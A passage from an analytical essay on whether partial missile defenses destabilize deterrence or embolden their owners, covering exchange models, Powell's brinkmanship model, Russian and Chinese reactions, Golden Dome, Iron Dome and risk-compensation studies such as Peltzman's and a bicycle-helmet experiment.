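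A shield over silos has the opposite effect. Suppose each interception saves one missile that the attack would have destroyed. If the shield stops 150 warheads, 350 missiles survive instead of 200. The attacker then suffers damage of 0.97, and its incentive to strike falls from 0.14 to 0.03. With 200 interceptions it falls to 0.02. The incentive never rises as the number of interceptions grows. If only one country defends its silos, the other has less incentive to attack, and the defended country's incentive doesn't change.

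### How much defense is too much

RAND's later work tried to account for arsenals more complicated than 1,000 identical warheads. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) extended their earlier method to nationwide missile defenses. They judged first-strike stability to be robust at the time, but concluded that a nationwide defense by either superpower against the other's strategic forces would generally erode it. They thought some level of defense might handle accidental launches, unauthorized attacks and third countries' missiles without eroding stability, but the planned first phase of SDI seemed to exceed that level.

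Kent and Thaler also considered effective bombers on both sides critical to any attempt to move from a world dominated by offense to one dominated by defense. The worked example shows why. If each side has 100 bomber weapons that always survive and that a missile shield can't stop, the attacker's loss from a first strike at K = 200 rises from 0 to 0.63, and its incentive to strike first falls from 1.00 to 0.37. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Crisis stability indices for adaptive two-layer defenses* similarly describes moderate defenses shifting most of both the first and the second strike onto aircraft.

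The worked example understates how destabilizing shields can be, because it assumes that a shield stops the same number of warheads whoever strikes first. In *Strategic Defenses*, Fetter explained why a system designed to stop 100 warheads from a single submarine might stop thousands in other circumstances. Much of the planned American system consisted of interceptors in orbit. Few of these interceptors are within reach if an attacker launches everything from one place, but if the launches are spread over the bases in Russia, the system can engage about six times as many land-based missiles while their engines are burning. The victim of a first strike also can't fire its submarine missiles in unison, which gives the interceptors more chances. In the example, a shield that stopped 50 warheads of a well-coordinated first strike but 150 of a poorly coordinated retaliation would create an incentive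 of 0.61, compared with 0.22 if K were fixed at 50.

Fetter started from a very stable balance. He calculated that even after a surprise attack, either the United States or Russia could retaliate with about 300 equivalent megatons, a measure of the area that blasts can destroy, and kill 60 to 100 million people. Raising the megatonnage by a third would add only 5 to 12 percent to the deaths, which supports treating part of the damage curve as flat.

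He then asked what a shield against limited attacks would require. Since losing even one city would count as failure, he required it to stop 99 percent of the warheads, which two independent layers can do if each stops 90 percent. The smallest system meeting this goal would have about 1,000 interceptors in space and 500 on the ground, and he thought it would already threaten both countries' ability to retaliate at the lower force levels they had agreed on. If he was right, the safe level that Kent and Thaler hoped for does not exist, at least for this kind of system. A weaker requirement might make a safe level possible, but the shield would then protect less well against the limited attacks that justified building it.

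Wilkening's Adelphi Paper *Ballistic Missile Defence and Strategic Stability* (2000) examines the same two quantities: how well defenses would have to work to meet specific security goals, and how much they might upset strategic stability. He saw no immediate need for an American national shield, in part because accidental or unauthorized Russian and Chinese attacks were unlikely. Like Glaser and Fetter, he was more hopeful about shooting down missiles during the boost phase, in his case from aircraft. In the worked example's terms, such a system can have a high K against a nearby regional power and a K close to zero against Russia or China, so the two requirements no longer conflict.

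### The arithmetic for China

Even a shield with poor interceptors can noticeably reduce the number of warheads that arrive from a smaller arsenal. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter estimated how many Chinese warheads would reach the United States after an American first strike. About 20 of China's 45 long-range missiles were in silos, and probably at most one of those would survive. Glaser and Fetter assumed that the other 25, which were mobile, would all survive. At 80 percent reliability, 20 of them would launch successfully. The United States would fire two interceptors at each warhead, each with a 30 percent chance of hitting. A warhead would get past both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so about 10 of the 20 would arrive.

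The same figures give a rough estimate of how many warheads would arrive if the United States waited and China fired first. If China fired all 45 missiles, with one warhead each, 36 would work. The United States had 44 interceptors, enough for two shots at 22 warheads, and about 25 warheads would arrive. Some of the silo missiles carried more than one warhead, so the number could be higher. An American first strike would therefore reduce the expected number of arrivals from about 25 to about 10.

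Glaser and Fetter estimated that even ten 200-kiloton warheads on the centers of the largest American cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce over a third of the country's output. Nobody would risk that by striking first in peacetime, but they pointed out that a president who expects a massive attack in a severe crisis is choosing between possibly suffering a first strike and definitely suffering retaliation.

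They also cited RAND estimates for 2017 that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would survive an American attack if China's forces were on low alert, and 41 to 72 on high alert. The gap is a rough measure of the pressure to attack early that they warned about.

The official goal for the American system was to stop each warhead with more than 90 percent probability. Planners often assumed four or five interceptors per warhead, so 44 interceptors could engage about ten warheads, and at the target success rate probably no more than one would get through. To reach 90 percent with four independent shots, each interceptor needs a 44 percent chance of hitting, somewhat above the 30 percent in the estimate.

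The weakest assumption in all these calculations is that interceptors succeed or fail independently. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next. In the extreme case, the whole system either works or fails, with a 30 percent chance that it stops all 20 warheads and a 70 percent chance that it stops none. An average of 14 warheads would then get through, but the actual number would always be 0 or 20. Glaser and Fetter expected that if China used decoys and attacked the tracking radars, the vast majority of its warheads would get through. China could blind the radars by setting off a nuclear weapon in space, just out of the interceptors' reach. In that case, the shield contributes very little, and most of the gain from striking first comes from destroying missiles on the ground.

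### An incentive is not a probability

In the 1986 *Star Wars* debate, Chapline questioned whether an incentive to strike first would lead to war. He thought it prejudicial to call a situation destabilizing just because one side had that incentive. He said he would be completely comfortable if the United States had a shield and the Soviet Union did not, though he expected the Soviet Union to respond by building its own, which would tend to restore a balance.

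Pike replied with what he called the "clever briefer" problem, the question of whether an adviser could offer exhausted leaders in a bunker a plausible theory of victory during a crisis worse than any so far. He conceded that nobody has data on how nuclear wars start, which makes a rigorous proof hard. An exchange model can at least show what the adviser could promise. In the worked example, he could promise to reduce damage only from 1.00 to 0.86 without shields, but to zero with shields that stop 200 warheads.

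RAND also worked on the human question of whether anyone would listen to him. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) modeled the leaders' decisions as well as the weapons. Chapline was still right on the narrower point, though. The calculations with two shields support Pike's argument, but those with one shield show only that the owner has more to gain from striking and that the other side has reason to worry. They don't give the probability of war.

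### Powell's model of brinkmanship

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, later formally modeled a one-sided shield for a different pair of opponents: the United States, with a shield, and a small nuclear state without one. Neither side plans a first strike, but the crisis between them may get out of control, an idea Powell took from the economist Thomas Schelling. The longer both sides hold on, the greater the risk of a nuclear attack that nobody decided on in advance. Each side must choose how much of this risk to accept before it backs down.

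Powell defined a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to win. Let w be the value of winning, s the cost of backing down and d the cost of suffering a nuclear attack. A state that accepts a risk r and then wins can expect w(1 − r) − dr. This is at least as good as backing down, which is worth −s, as long as r is no greater than

R = (w + s) / (w + d).

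A shield with effectiveness e, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, reduces the cost of an attack to (1 − e)d. The state then behaves as if its resolve were

R(e) = (w + s) / (w + (1 − e)d).

Suppose winning is worth 10, backing down 0 and an attack −90 (again, invented numbers). Resolve is 10 percent without a shield. It rises to 18 percent with a shield that is 50 percent effective, 36 percent with one that is 80 percent effective, and 69 percent with one that is 95 percent effective. Most of the increase comes between 80 and 95 percent effectiveness.

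The crisis works like an auction in which the two sides bid risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk set by the lower bid, because the crisis ends when one side gives up. A better shield raises the United States' bid and lowers the small state's, yet the risk they run can still rise and then fall as the shield improves. Suppose that without a shield the United States would quit at a risk of 1 percent and the small state at 5 percent, so they run a risk of 1 percent. A fairly good shield changes the bids to 3 and 4 percent, and the risk rises to 3 percent. A better one changes them to 10 and 2 percent, and the risk falls to 2 percent. If the shield is nearly perfect, the small state doesn't resist in the first place.

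In Powell's full model, neither side knows exactly how much the other cares about winning. The United States decides whether to intervene, and the small state decides whether to resist. If it is obvious which side is more determined, the other gives in at once and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more determined one, and a shield that raises American resolve from clearly lower to roughly equal creates this doubt.

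For his main results, Powell assumed that the small state was probably the more determined side, as supporters of missile defense often said of rogue states. The small state put even odds on American resolve being 10 percent or less, while the United States was 90 percent confident that the small state's resolve was at least that high. He then varied the shield's quality. A poor or moderate shield changed little, because the balance still clearly favored the small state. As the shield became good, the United States intervened more often and pressed harder, and the probability of a nuclear attack rose. That probability peaked when the shield was very effective, and it fell below its level without a shield only when the shield was virtually flawless.

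A shield also stops some of the missiles, so the probability that a weapon hits the United States is the probability of an attack multiplied by 1 − e. Powell found that as the shield improves, this probability also rises, peaks at a high level of effectiveness and then falls. It rises at first because the United States mostly gives way in confrontations without a shield, which is safe, and contests more of them with one. A state that already ran its maximum risk would be hit less often with a shield. In the invented example, the largest tolerable chance of being hit falls from 10 percent without a shield to about 7 percent at e = 0.8. But states usually run much less risk than the maximum. In one of Powell's cases, a state with a resolve of 10 percent ran a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

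For comparison, Powell reported that the system had to be designed to be 95 percent effective against a small attack. Former Defense Secretary William Perry thought it might reach 80 to 90 percent on the test range within a few years, but much less in operation.

This result changes the argument that a shield tempts its owner to take risks. Glaser and Fetter had expected an owner who knows that the shield leaks to behave much as before, so the danger seemed to require leaders who overrate it. In Powell's model, the United States knows how good the shield is and still presses harder, because the shield lowers the expected damage from a disaster. On balance the shield makes the United States better off, since it wins more often, although it also runs a greater risk of a nuclear strike. A government could reasonably accept that trade, but the people living in the target cities might disagree.

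The result also depends heavily on the small state starting out as the more determined side. The less determined it seems, the sooner a better shield starts to clarify the balance and reduce the risk. The model doesn't let the small state react with alarm by building more missiles, firing early or attacking the shield. The state's only response to a better shield is to become more cautious.

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, used a simple bargaining game to show that toughness on one side provokes toughness on the other if conflict brings small losses and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness encourages the other side to give way. They too found that the probability of conflict doesn't simply rise or fall with the losses it brings. A city shield that reduces the losses from war and makes a first strike more rewarding moves a pair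 of rivals toward the dangerous first case. Powell's small state has no first-strike advantage to exploit, so it belongs in the second.

### What the models assume about the shield's quality

All these calculations assume that both sides know how good the shield is, which is K in the worked example and e in Powell's model. Powell's players are uncertain about each other's determination, but not about how well the interceptors work. Real governments have to estimate the shield's quality, and Carter expected the owner and the rival to err in opposite directions.

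Suppose the owner of a shield believes it stops 50 warheads, while the rival, planning for the worst, assumes it stops 200. In the worked example, the owner puts its own incentive to strike first at 0.22, but the rival puts it at 1.00. The rival may then prepare for an attack that the owner does not intend to make. If instead the owner believes the shield stops 200 warheads and it actually stops 50, the owner may strike expecting no damage and suffer damage of 0.78.

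An owner who doubts the shield will not necessarily be cautious. Suppose the owner thinks the shield is equally likely to stop 200 warheads or none. Averaging the two outcomes gives an incentive of 0.57, higher than the 0.37 from a shield that is certain to stop 100. If the owner plans for the worse outcome instead, the incentive is only 0.14. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on the temperament of the people deciding, which cannot be determined from an exchange model.

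Bania included uncertain effectiveness in a brinkmanship model and still concluded that national defenses tend to destabilize, so Powell's result may not depend on perfect knowledge. However, both models assume that the owner's estimate of the shield's quality bears some relation to its real quality.

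## What states did when partial missile defenses were built

Governments have built partial missile defenses since the 1960s. For some of these defenses, there is a fair record of how well they worked, what each side believed about them, and what each side did. The critics' two arguments predict that alarmed rivals reacted more strongly than the defenses' performance warranted, and that owners took risks they would otherwise have avoided.

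The historical evidence is limited because there are only a handful of cases, and the rivals in them were also arming for other reasons. No government has yet had to depend on a partial missile defense in a crisis close to nuclear war. No country has had a near-complete defense against a large arsenal either, so researchers can compare partial defense only with no defense.

### The interceptors around Moscow

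By late 1966 the United States had evidence that the Soviet Union was deploying a missile defense around Moscow, which NATO called Galosh. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so a near miss could destroy an incoming missile, but there were far too few to stop a full American attack. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two countries limited the defense of any one region to 100 interceptors, at a time when the United States had thousands of warheads.

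*Defending the United States* (Sankaran and Fetter, 2022) cites former defense secretary James Schlesinger's recollection that the Soviet deployment still set off extensive American research into ways of defeating it. The United States soon had various ways to confuse and evade the interceptors. From 1970 it also deployed missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Pentagon analysts had earlier predicted that the Soviet Union would respond to an American shield with multiple warheads and decoys, the same measures the United States went on to adopt.

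It is hard to say how much of the multiple-warhead program was a response to Moscow's interceptors. Extra warheads could overwhelm a defense, but they also let the United States cover more targets without building more missiles. For a time, American intelligence analysts suspected that a second Soviet system, the "Tallinn line", was also a missile defense. It was actually designed to shoot down aircraft, so the United States was partly reacting to a missile defense that didn't exist. The program also continued after the 1972 treaty had made a large Soviet missile defense unlikely, which suggests that it had other purposes too. A defender of the program could answer that the treaty might have collapsed.

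Whatever its causes, the multiple-warhead program had the dangerous side effect of giving both sides more to gain by firing first, which is the problem the exchange models measure. If each side's silo-based missiles carry three warheads, one missile can in principle destroy three enemy missiles and their nine warheads. To the extent that Moscow's interceptors led the United States to adopt multiple warheads, that reaction did more harm than the interceptors could have done by stopping American missiles.

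Britain's reaction is easier to explain, because it could count on having only one of its four submarines at sea. Each submarine carried 16 Polaris missiles, and each missile carried three warheads that all fell on the same target area. One submarine could therefore send 48 warheads against Moscow, which might have 100 interceptors. A defense that was a nuisance to the United States could have taken away Britain's ability to destroy Moscow, which British planners regarded as the basis of their deterrent.

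Britain responded with Chevaline, a secret program that replaced the three warheads on each missile with two hardened ones and a load of decoys. The government revealed it to Parliament only in January 1980, when the cost had reached about £1 billion, and it entered service in 1982. Britain had given up a third of its warheads to get the rest past the interceptors. Since the decoys' only purpose was to defeat the interceptors, Chevaline is the clearest case of a partial shield causing a rival to act. But the harm was mostly to the British budget. Chevaline did not obviously make war more likely, because it gave Britain no new ability to disarm the Soviet Union and restored a threat of retaliation that the shield had put in doubt.

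We can learn less from this case about whether a partial defense tempts its owner to risk a confrontation. Soviet leaders agreed in 1972 to keep their missile defense small, which would have been odd if they were relying on it to win one.

The Moscow system also put pressure on President Lyndon Johnson to build an American one. In January 1967 he gathered the past and current science advisers and heads of defense research, along with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and reportedly asked whether the proposed system would work against the Soviet Union. They overwhelmingly said no. Johnson postponed the decision, the Republican National Committee attacked him for it, and by 1968 he was funding a scaled-down version. He had an election to consider and had been told the system wouldn't work, but a foreign government watching these events might have concluded that the Americans believed it would.

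The alarm subsided once the treaty had capped both sides' defenses. Sankaran and Fetter note that neither country deployed significant missile defenses for a decade, and that the treaty opened the way to the first agreed limits on offensive weapons. Moscow kept its partial defense throughout. This is some evidence for the claim about passage, since an imperfect defense that everyone expected to stay small proved tolerable, at least between two countries with very large arsenals.

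### The American shield against North Korea

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. By 2004 his administration had declared a national shield, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, operational with five interceptors. The system is meant to hit North Korean warheads while they coast through space. It later grew to 44 interceptors. That was fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed around Moscow, although the treaty had banned any defense of a whole country.

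The system has never worked well. According to Sankaran and Fetter, it had hit its target in about half of its twenty flight tests by June 2021, under favorable conditions. The first ten tests used prototypes or substitutes for the real interceptors. Several took place in daytime and good weather, and early ones relied on information that defenders would not have in a real attack. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, has not shown that the system can deal with simple decoys.

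If each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting, and the United States fires four at every warhead, the chance that all four miss is 0.5^4, or about 6 percent. With 44 interceptors it could engage eleven warheads this way. The chance of stopping all eleven would be 0.9375^11, or about 49 percent. Decoys, or a flaw shared by all the interceptors, would lower that chance.

Carter had expected owners to doubt their shields, and many American specialists did doubt this one. A panel on flight testing warned in 1998 of a "rush to failure", and in 2000 the Pentagon's testing office said that nobody could reliably predict effective performance under realistic conditions. Decision-makers were more confident, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld compared the failed tests to the Wright brothers' early crashes. The physicist Herbert York had rejected a similar argument in 1969. When people said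 that a country able to reach the moon could build a missile defense, he replied that the comparison would be fair if someone jerked the moon away just before the astronauts landed.

The administration's confidence made the shield worse. The administration deployed the first version of the "kill vehicle", the part that collides with the warhead, three years before its first flight test, and the second version more than five years before. Fixing the second version raised its cost from $236 million to nearly $2 billion. In 2014 the Pentagon began work on a more reliable replacement with a proper testing plan. After North Korea tested intercontinental missiles in 2017, the Pentagon sped up the work and cut the number of tests. It canceled the project in 2019 because the design flaws were too serious, which also ended the plan to have 64 interceptors by 2023.

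### How Russia and China reacted

Russia had more than enough missiles to overwhelm this system, as American officials often pointed out. But Russian officials were thinking about what would happen after an American first strike. Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with them for President Clinton, recalled that they calculated that precision weapons might disable 90 percent of their deterrent. They feared that even a limited shield could then intercept the remaining missiles, and that the United States could expand the shield quickly.

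Even Russia's worst case, in which the United States strikes first and then intercepts the surviving missiles, would require a much larger shield than the one the United States built. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* gives an estimate of 330 Russian land-based intercontinental missiles and 192 on submarines. If an American attack destroyed 90 percent of them, about 52 would survive, many with several warheads, and the United States could fire four interceptors at each of only eleven warheads. Russia's fear makes sense only if it is about a larger shield the United States might build later. Glaser and Fetter predicted this in 2001.

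In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin told the Russian parliament that American missile defense would lead to "the complete devaluation" of Russia's nuclear forces. He presented a set of new weapons, including:

- Sarmat, a heavy missile that could approach from the south and avoid the defenses in Alaska
- Avangard, a glider that maneuvers at high speed
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo
- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile

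Sankaran and Fetter argue that the features of these weapons make little or no sense except as ways of defeating missile defenses. This seems right for a torpedo that crosses an ocean. It is less convincing for Kinzhal and Tsirkon, two shorter-range missiles on Putin's list that have obvious uses in a regional war. They also acknowledge that parts of the Russian arms industry exaggerate the American threat to win larger budgets. Russia built stranger weapons at considerable expense while its overall arsenal shrank, and Putin himself said that the total number of weapons was falling on both sides.

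The shield was potentially a greater threat to China, which had a much smaller force. *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense* (Zhao, 2020) explains why American assurances about North Korea could not settle the matter, even if they were sincere. The United States appeared to have sized its interceptor force to handle about eleven North Korean missiles. China had about 68 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States from Chinese territory, so a first strike that destroyed 57 of them would leave it with eleven too. Chinese and North Korean missiles would also follow similar paths toward America. A shield that could stop a North Korean attack would therefore worry China.

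Chinese experts did not think American assurances about missile defense were sincere. In 2010 the Obama administration said that its national shield could not cope with a large Russian or Chinese attack. Americans meant this as reassurance, but Zhao found that Chinese experts took it as an admission that the United States lacked the means. Hardly any of them doubted that it would build a shield against China if it could. The Trump administration's 2019 missile defense review again said that the United States relied on deterrence against China and Russia. But at the launch, Trump said that the goal was to destroy any missile fired at the United States "anywhere, anytime, anyplace", and Chinese experts gave more weight to his speech than to the review.

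This kind of suspicion doesn't depend on overrating the shield. Zhao quotes a Chinese expert who warned colleagues that overestimating its military effectiveness might distract them from the intentions behind it. Unlike Carter's enemy planner, who assumed the worst about the technology, this expert assumed the worst about Washington, so better information about failed tests would not reassure him.

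American restraint didn't help much either. The Obama administration tried to ease Russian fears by replacing Bush's plan for interceptors in Europe with a more modest one, then canceling that plan's most capable phase. Russia kept criticizing the program, and some American policymakers concluded that such gestures were a waste of effort.

### What else could explain the Chinese buildup

Chinese experts often cite American missile defense as one of the main reasons for expanding their country's nuclear forces. In July 2021 *The Economist* reported that China was building hundreds of new missile silos. Sankaran and Fetter thought this might be partly a response to American defenses. If so, it is the largest reaction to a partial defense since the Cold War.

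The timing of China's buildup fits this explanation poorly. The American shield had stopped growing at 44 interceptors, its planned expansion had just collapsed, and its test record was public. If China was responding to the shield as it stood, its buildup should have come earlier or been smaller. Because silos and missiles take years to build, China may have been responding to the shield it expected in the 2030s, but that explanation could fit a buildup of almost any size.

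Before the silos came to light, Zhao had found China's fears puzzling. In the mid-1980s, China had about 240 nuclear weapons and the United States more than 23,000, a ratio of nearly 100 to 1. Only about twenty Chinese missiles could reach America, but Chinese leaders thought that was enough. By 2020, the ratio had fallen to about 12 to 1 and roughly 116 Chinese missiles could reach America, yet Chinese experts seemed no less worried.

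Missile defense is one possible reason for China's nuclear buildup, but Zhao lists several others. American weapons and surveillance had improved, so China might lose more of its missiles in a first strike. Relations with Washington had deteriorated. China was richer, its leaders associated nuclear forces with great-power status, and its officers wanted more options than firing everything at once. The military services also had programs to protect, and they could justify almost any new weapon as a way to penetrate missile defenses. Zhao found no public Chinese analysis that would let an outsider separate these causes, and he suspected that the Chinese government had not separated them either.

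Americans therefore had their own reasons for suspicion. Many Chinese experts favored what they called "system penetration", which means attacking every part of a missile defense, including its satellites, radars, communications and interceptors. The weapons for this are useful in any war with the United States. An American who sees China building them can't tell whether it wants to preserve its deterrent or win a much broader military competition. (The dispute over the American THAAD battery in South Korea in 2016 left a similar doubt about what China was objecting to.)

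Some of these reactions would be more dangerous in a crisis than extra missiles in silos. Chinese leaders have raised the possibility of keeping nuclear forces ready to launch as soon as they detect an attack, which would increase the risk that a false alarm leads to a launch. Parts of a missile defense can also become targets. Zhao cites a large radar in Taiwan that detects conventional missiles but could also help warn the United States of a nuclear attack. If China destroyed it during a war over Taiwan, American leaders might think that a nuclear strike was coming and escalate.

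Zhao's analysis also complicates the case for boost-phase defense, which Glaser, Fetter and Wilkening all liked and which Sankaran and Fetter proposed to base on drones over the Sea of Japan. Zhao agreed that such a system would pose very little threat to China's land-based missiles, but the United States could move the drones close to the coastal waters where Chinese submarines might launch missiles. The design is still much less threatening than interceptors in Alaska, but a suspicious rival could find reason to fear it.

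### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missile attacks from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", dropping the distinction his predecessors had tried to maintain between these adversaries. The program became Golden Dome. In a joint statement in May 2025, before the United States had built any of the new parts, Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilizing. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said it had strong offensive implications, would increase the risk of an arms race in space, and should be abandoned. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States, though he thought it would make talks on strategic stability necessary.

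The system the Pentagon is preparing is more limited, at least at first. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September 2026 that it would have two stages. The first, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against a rogue state's attack or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders before they can respond. The second, due by 2035, would add technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

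Protecting the people who would order retaliation can strengthen deterrence, by the reasoning Lakoff and York accepted. Trump's order also named a secure ability to strike back among its goals. If the United States stopped after the first stage, China and Russia would have fairly little to complain about, but they know from the order that there is a second stage.

The most ambitious part of Golden Dome is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which does not yet exist (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* cites critics who think that stopping even ten missiles could take tens of thousands of satellites. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that twelve companies had passed ground tests of components. Flight tests are to begin in 2027. The Space Force has promised to demonstrate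 an initial capability in 2028, but people familiar with the program told The Straits Times that the first attempt to intercept a target would come in 2029 (*Pentagon sets funds and dates for secret Golden Dome space programme*).

Golden Dome may run out of money before the technology is ready. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting all of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026. Trump asked for another $18 billion for the 2027 budget year, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that it was unlikely to come. Later in the autumn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said the program might not have enough funding. How Russia and China might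 respond was still an open question in a Congressional Research Service report of November 4.

At the end of 2026, the new shield consists mainly of plans, old systems and component tests. The Pentagon has kept the design secret and refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office. Guetlein has said that secrecy keeps adversaries from getting ahead, and it may. But it also leaves Russian and Chinese planners unsure whether to prepare for a modest system in 2028 or the total protection that Trump promised, and cautious planners will prepare for total protection.

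It is too early to blame Golden Dome for any particular weapon. Putin presented his new weapons seven years before Trump's order, and China's silos were under construction by 2021. American supporters of the shield cite these buildups as a reason to build it. The Atlantic Council, for example, points to China's 460 intercontinental missiles and 300 silos. Each government is now partly right when it gives the other's program as the reason for its own.

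### Israel's Iron Dome

The cases above provide little evidence on whether a missile defense makes its owner bolder, because nobody has used those defenses in war. Israel, however, has used Iron Dome since 2011 against short-range rockets, mostly from Gaza. The system predicts where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground.

Iron Dome's success rate is easy to misunderstand because it depends on which rockets are counted. In the fighting of November 2012, armed groups in Gaza fired about 1,500 rockets. Iron Dome intercepted about 420, and about 60 landed in built-up areas. It stopped 28 percent of all the rockets but roughly 88 percent of those that threatened a town. The Israeli military gave a rate of about 85 percent for 2012 and about 90 percent for 2014.

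Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the true rate in these conflicts was 10 percent or less. He studied videos of the interceptors' smoke trails and argued that most interceptors approached from the side or from behind, where they were unlikely to destroy a rocket's warhead. Israeli officials and many engineers rejected this. Israel's low casualties seem to support the official figures, but sirens and shelters also saved lives, and the rockets were inaccurate. The exact rate matters less here than most Israelis' belief that the system worked.

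That belief might have eased the pressure to escalate. A government whose citizens are dying from rocket fire has to respond quickly, and a ground invasion is the obvious choice. In 2012 Israel called up reservists for an invasion and then accepted a ceasefire after eight days. But the other major rounds of fighting do not show a consistent effect.

| Fighting in Gaza | Iron Dome in use | Length | Israeli ground invasion |
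|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | No | About 3 weeks | Yes |
| 2012 | Yes | 8 days | No |
| 2014 | Yes | 50 days | Yes |
| 2021 | Yes | 11 days | No |

Two of the three rounds with Iron Dome were short and involved no invasion, which fits the hopeful view. The other, in 2014, was the longest of all four rounds, which fits the claim that a protected public will tolerate a longer war. Rockets killed very few Israeli civilians over those seven weeks, while more than 2,000 Palestinians died. Israel would plausibly have sought a quicker end, through a ceasefire or a larger invasion, if rockets had been killing people in Tel Aviv every day. But Israel sent troops in mainly to destroy tunnels, against which Iron Dome was useless, and the Egyptian and American mediation that helped end the 2012 fighting was less successful in 2014. Four cases with this many differences between them are not enough to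 isolate Iron Dome's effect.

Iron Dome may also have had a slower effect, making it easier for Israel to live with an unsolved conflict. If rockets are only a nuisance, there is less reason to negotiate with the groups firing them or to remove those groups by force. On October 7, 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets while its fighters broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people. Iron Dome protected Israelis from rockets, the most visible threat, but not from the deadlier ground attack. Israel had made many other mistakes, including misreading intelligence about the attack, so it would be unfair to blame Iron Dome for the deaths.

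Israel's defenses against longer-range missiles produced a similarly mixed result. In April 2024 Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of them, and Israel replied with a small strike that ended the exchange. If the attack had killed hundreds of people, the government would have found a small reply much harder to defend. In June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran, knowing that Iran would fire back. Some missiles got through and killed about 30 people, losses the government was evidently prepared to accept. Confidence in its missile defenses probably made Israel's decision easier, but by then Israel had also badly weakened Iran's air defenses and its ally Hezbollah, and was alarmed by Iran's nuclear program.

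The Atlantic Council argues for an American missile shield by citing the recent fighting in the Middle East, where it estimates that hundreds and perhaps thousands more people would have died without missile defenses. That may well be true of the attacks that took place, but the estimate doesn't account for how many of them would have happened if nobody had felt protected.

Iron Dome is also a poor guide to nuclear war. A rocket that gets through usually damages a building or kills a few people, while a single nuclear warhead could destroy a city. A government can learn from experience how many rockets get through and decide that it can bear the losses, but no government can learn about a nuclear shield this way.

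### Would an American president take more risks?

In his 2019 essay "It Can Get You into Trouble, but It Can't Get You Out", Eric Gomez, then a defense analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that missile defense could embolden the United States. Leaders who trust their missile defenses may enter a confrontation they would otherwise have avoided, then find that the defenses can't protect them if it goes wrong.

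The best evidence for the first half of this is what President Trump said in 2017, when North Korea tested two missiles that could reach the United States. In August he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and in October he said in a television interview that American interceptors could knock out a missile 97 percent of the time. Four interceptors together might in theory achieve about that rate, which is roughly twice the success rate of a single interceptor in tests under favorable conditions. If Trump believed the figure, he would have thought the United States was much safer than it was.

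But Trump did not attack North Korea, and the next year he met its leader. His threats may have had more to do with his style than with the interceptors. North Korea could also have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul with ordinary artillery. That danger had discouraged American presidents from attacking long before North Korea had intercontinental missiles, and interceptors in Alaska could not remove it. The Pentagon responded to the new missiles by hurrying to add 20 more interceptors, which suggests it did not think the existing ones were enough.

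## What experiments and simulation games show about protection and risk-taking

Nobody can know what Trump would have said to North Korea in 2017 if the United States had had no interceptors. An experiment can answer that kind of question by giving protection to some people, withholding it from others and comparing what they do. Researchers have done this with bicycle helmets. There is much less evidence about missile shields and AI laboratories, and most of it comes from role-playing games.

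### Seat belts and bicycle helmets

The idea that protected people take more risk is called risk compensation, and its most famous statement is the economist Sam Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975). From the mid-1960s the US government required seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20 percent higher without it. Peltzman used figures from 1947 to 1965 to predict what the death rate would have been without the rules, and found that the actual rate was about the same. He concluded that the benefit had been almost completely canceled by less careful driving, along with safety features that people would have bought anyway. His year-by-year figures suggested that fewer people died inside cars while more pedestrians died, although his comparison between states did not show this.

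The pedestrians are relevant to AI because much of the harm from a hastily built system would also fall on people who had no say in it. But Peltzman's study was not an experiment, and its result depends on his forecast of what would have happened without the rules. A somewhat different forecast would have given a different answer.

Risk-taking also has to increase a lot to cancel out a strong protection completely. If a device prevents half the deaths in crashes, the number of crashes has to double before it stops saving lives. If it prevents 90 percent, there have to be ten times as many crashes, but if it prevents only 20 percent, a 25 percent increase is enough. So it takes less extra risk to cancel out a weak protection, but a weak protection also gives people less reason to change their behavior.

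In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) ran an experiment with 80 people at the University of Bath. They told participants they were tracking eye movements, and attached the eye tracker to a bicycle helmet for 39 people and to a baseball cap for the other 41. Each person then inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen. Every pump earned pretend money, but each balloon was set to burst at a random point between the first and 128th pumps, and players lost the money if the balloon burst before they stopped.

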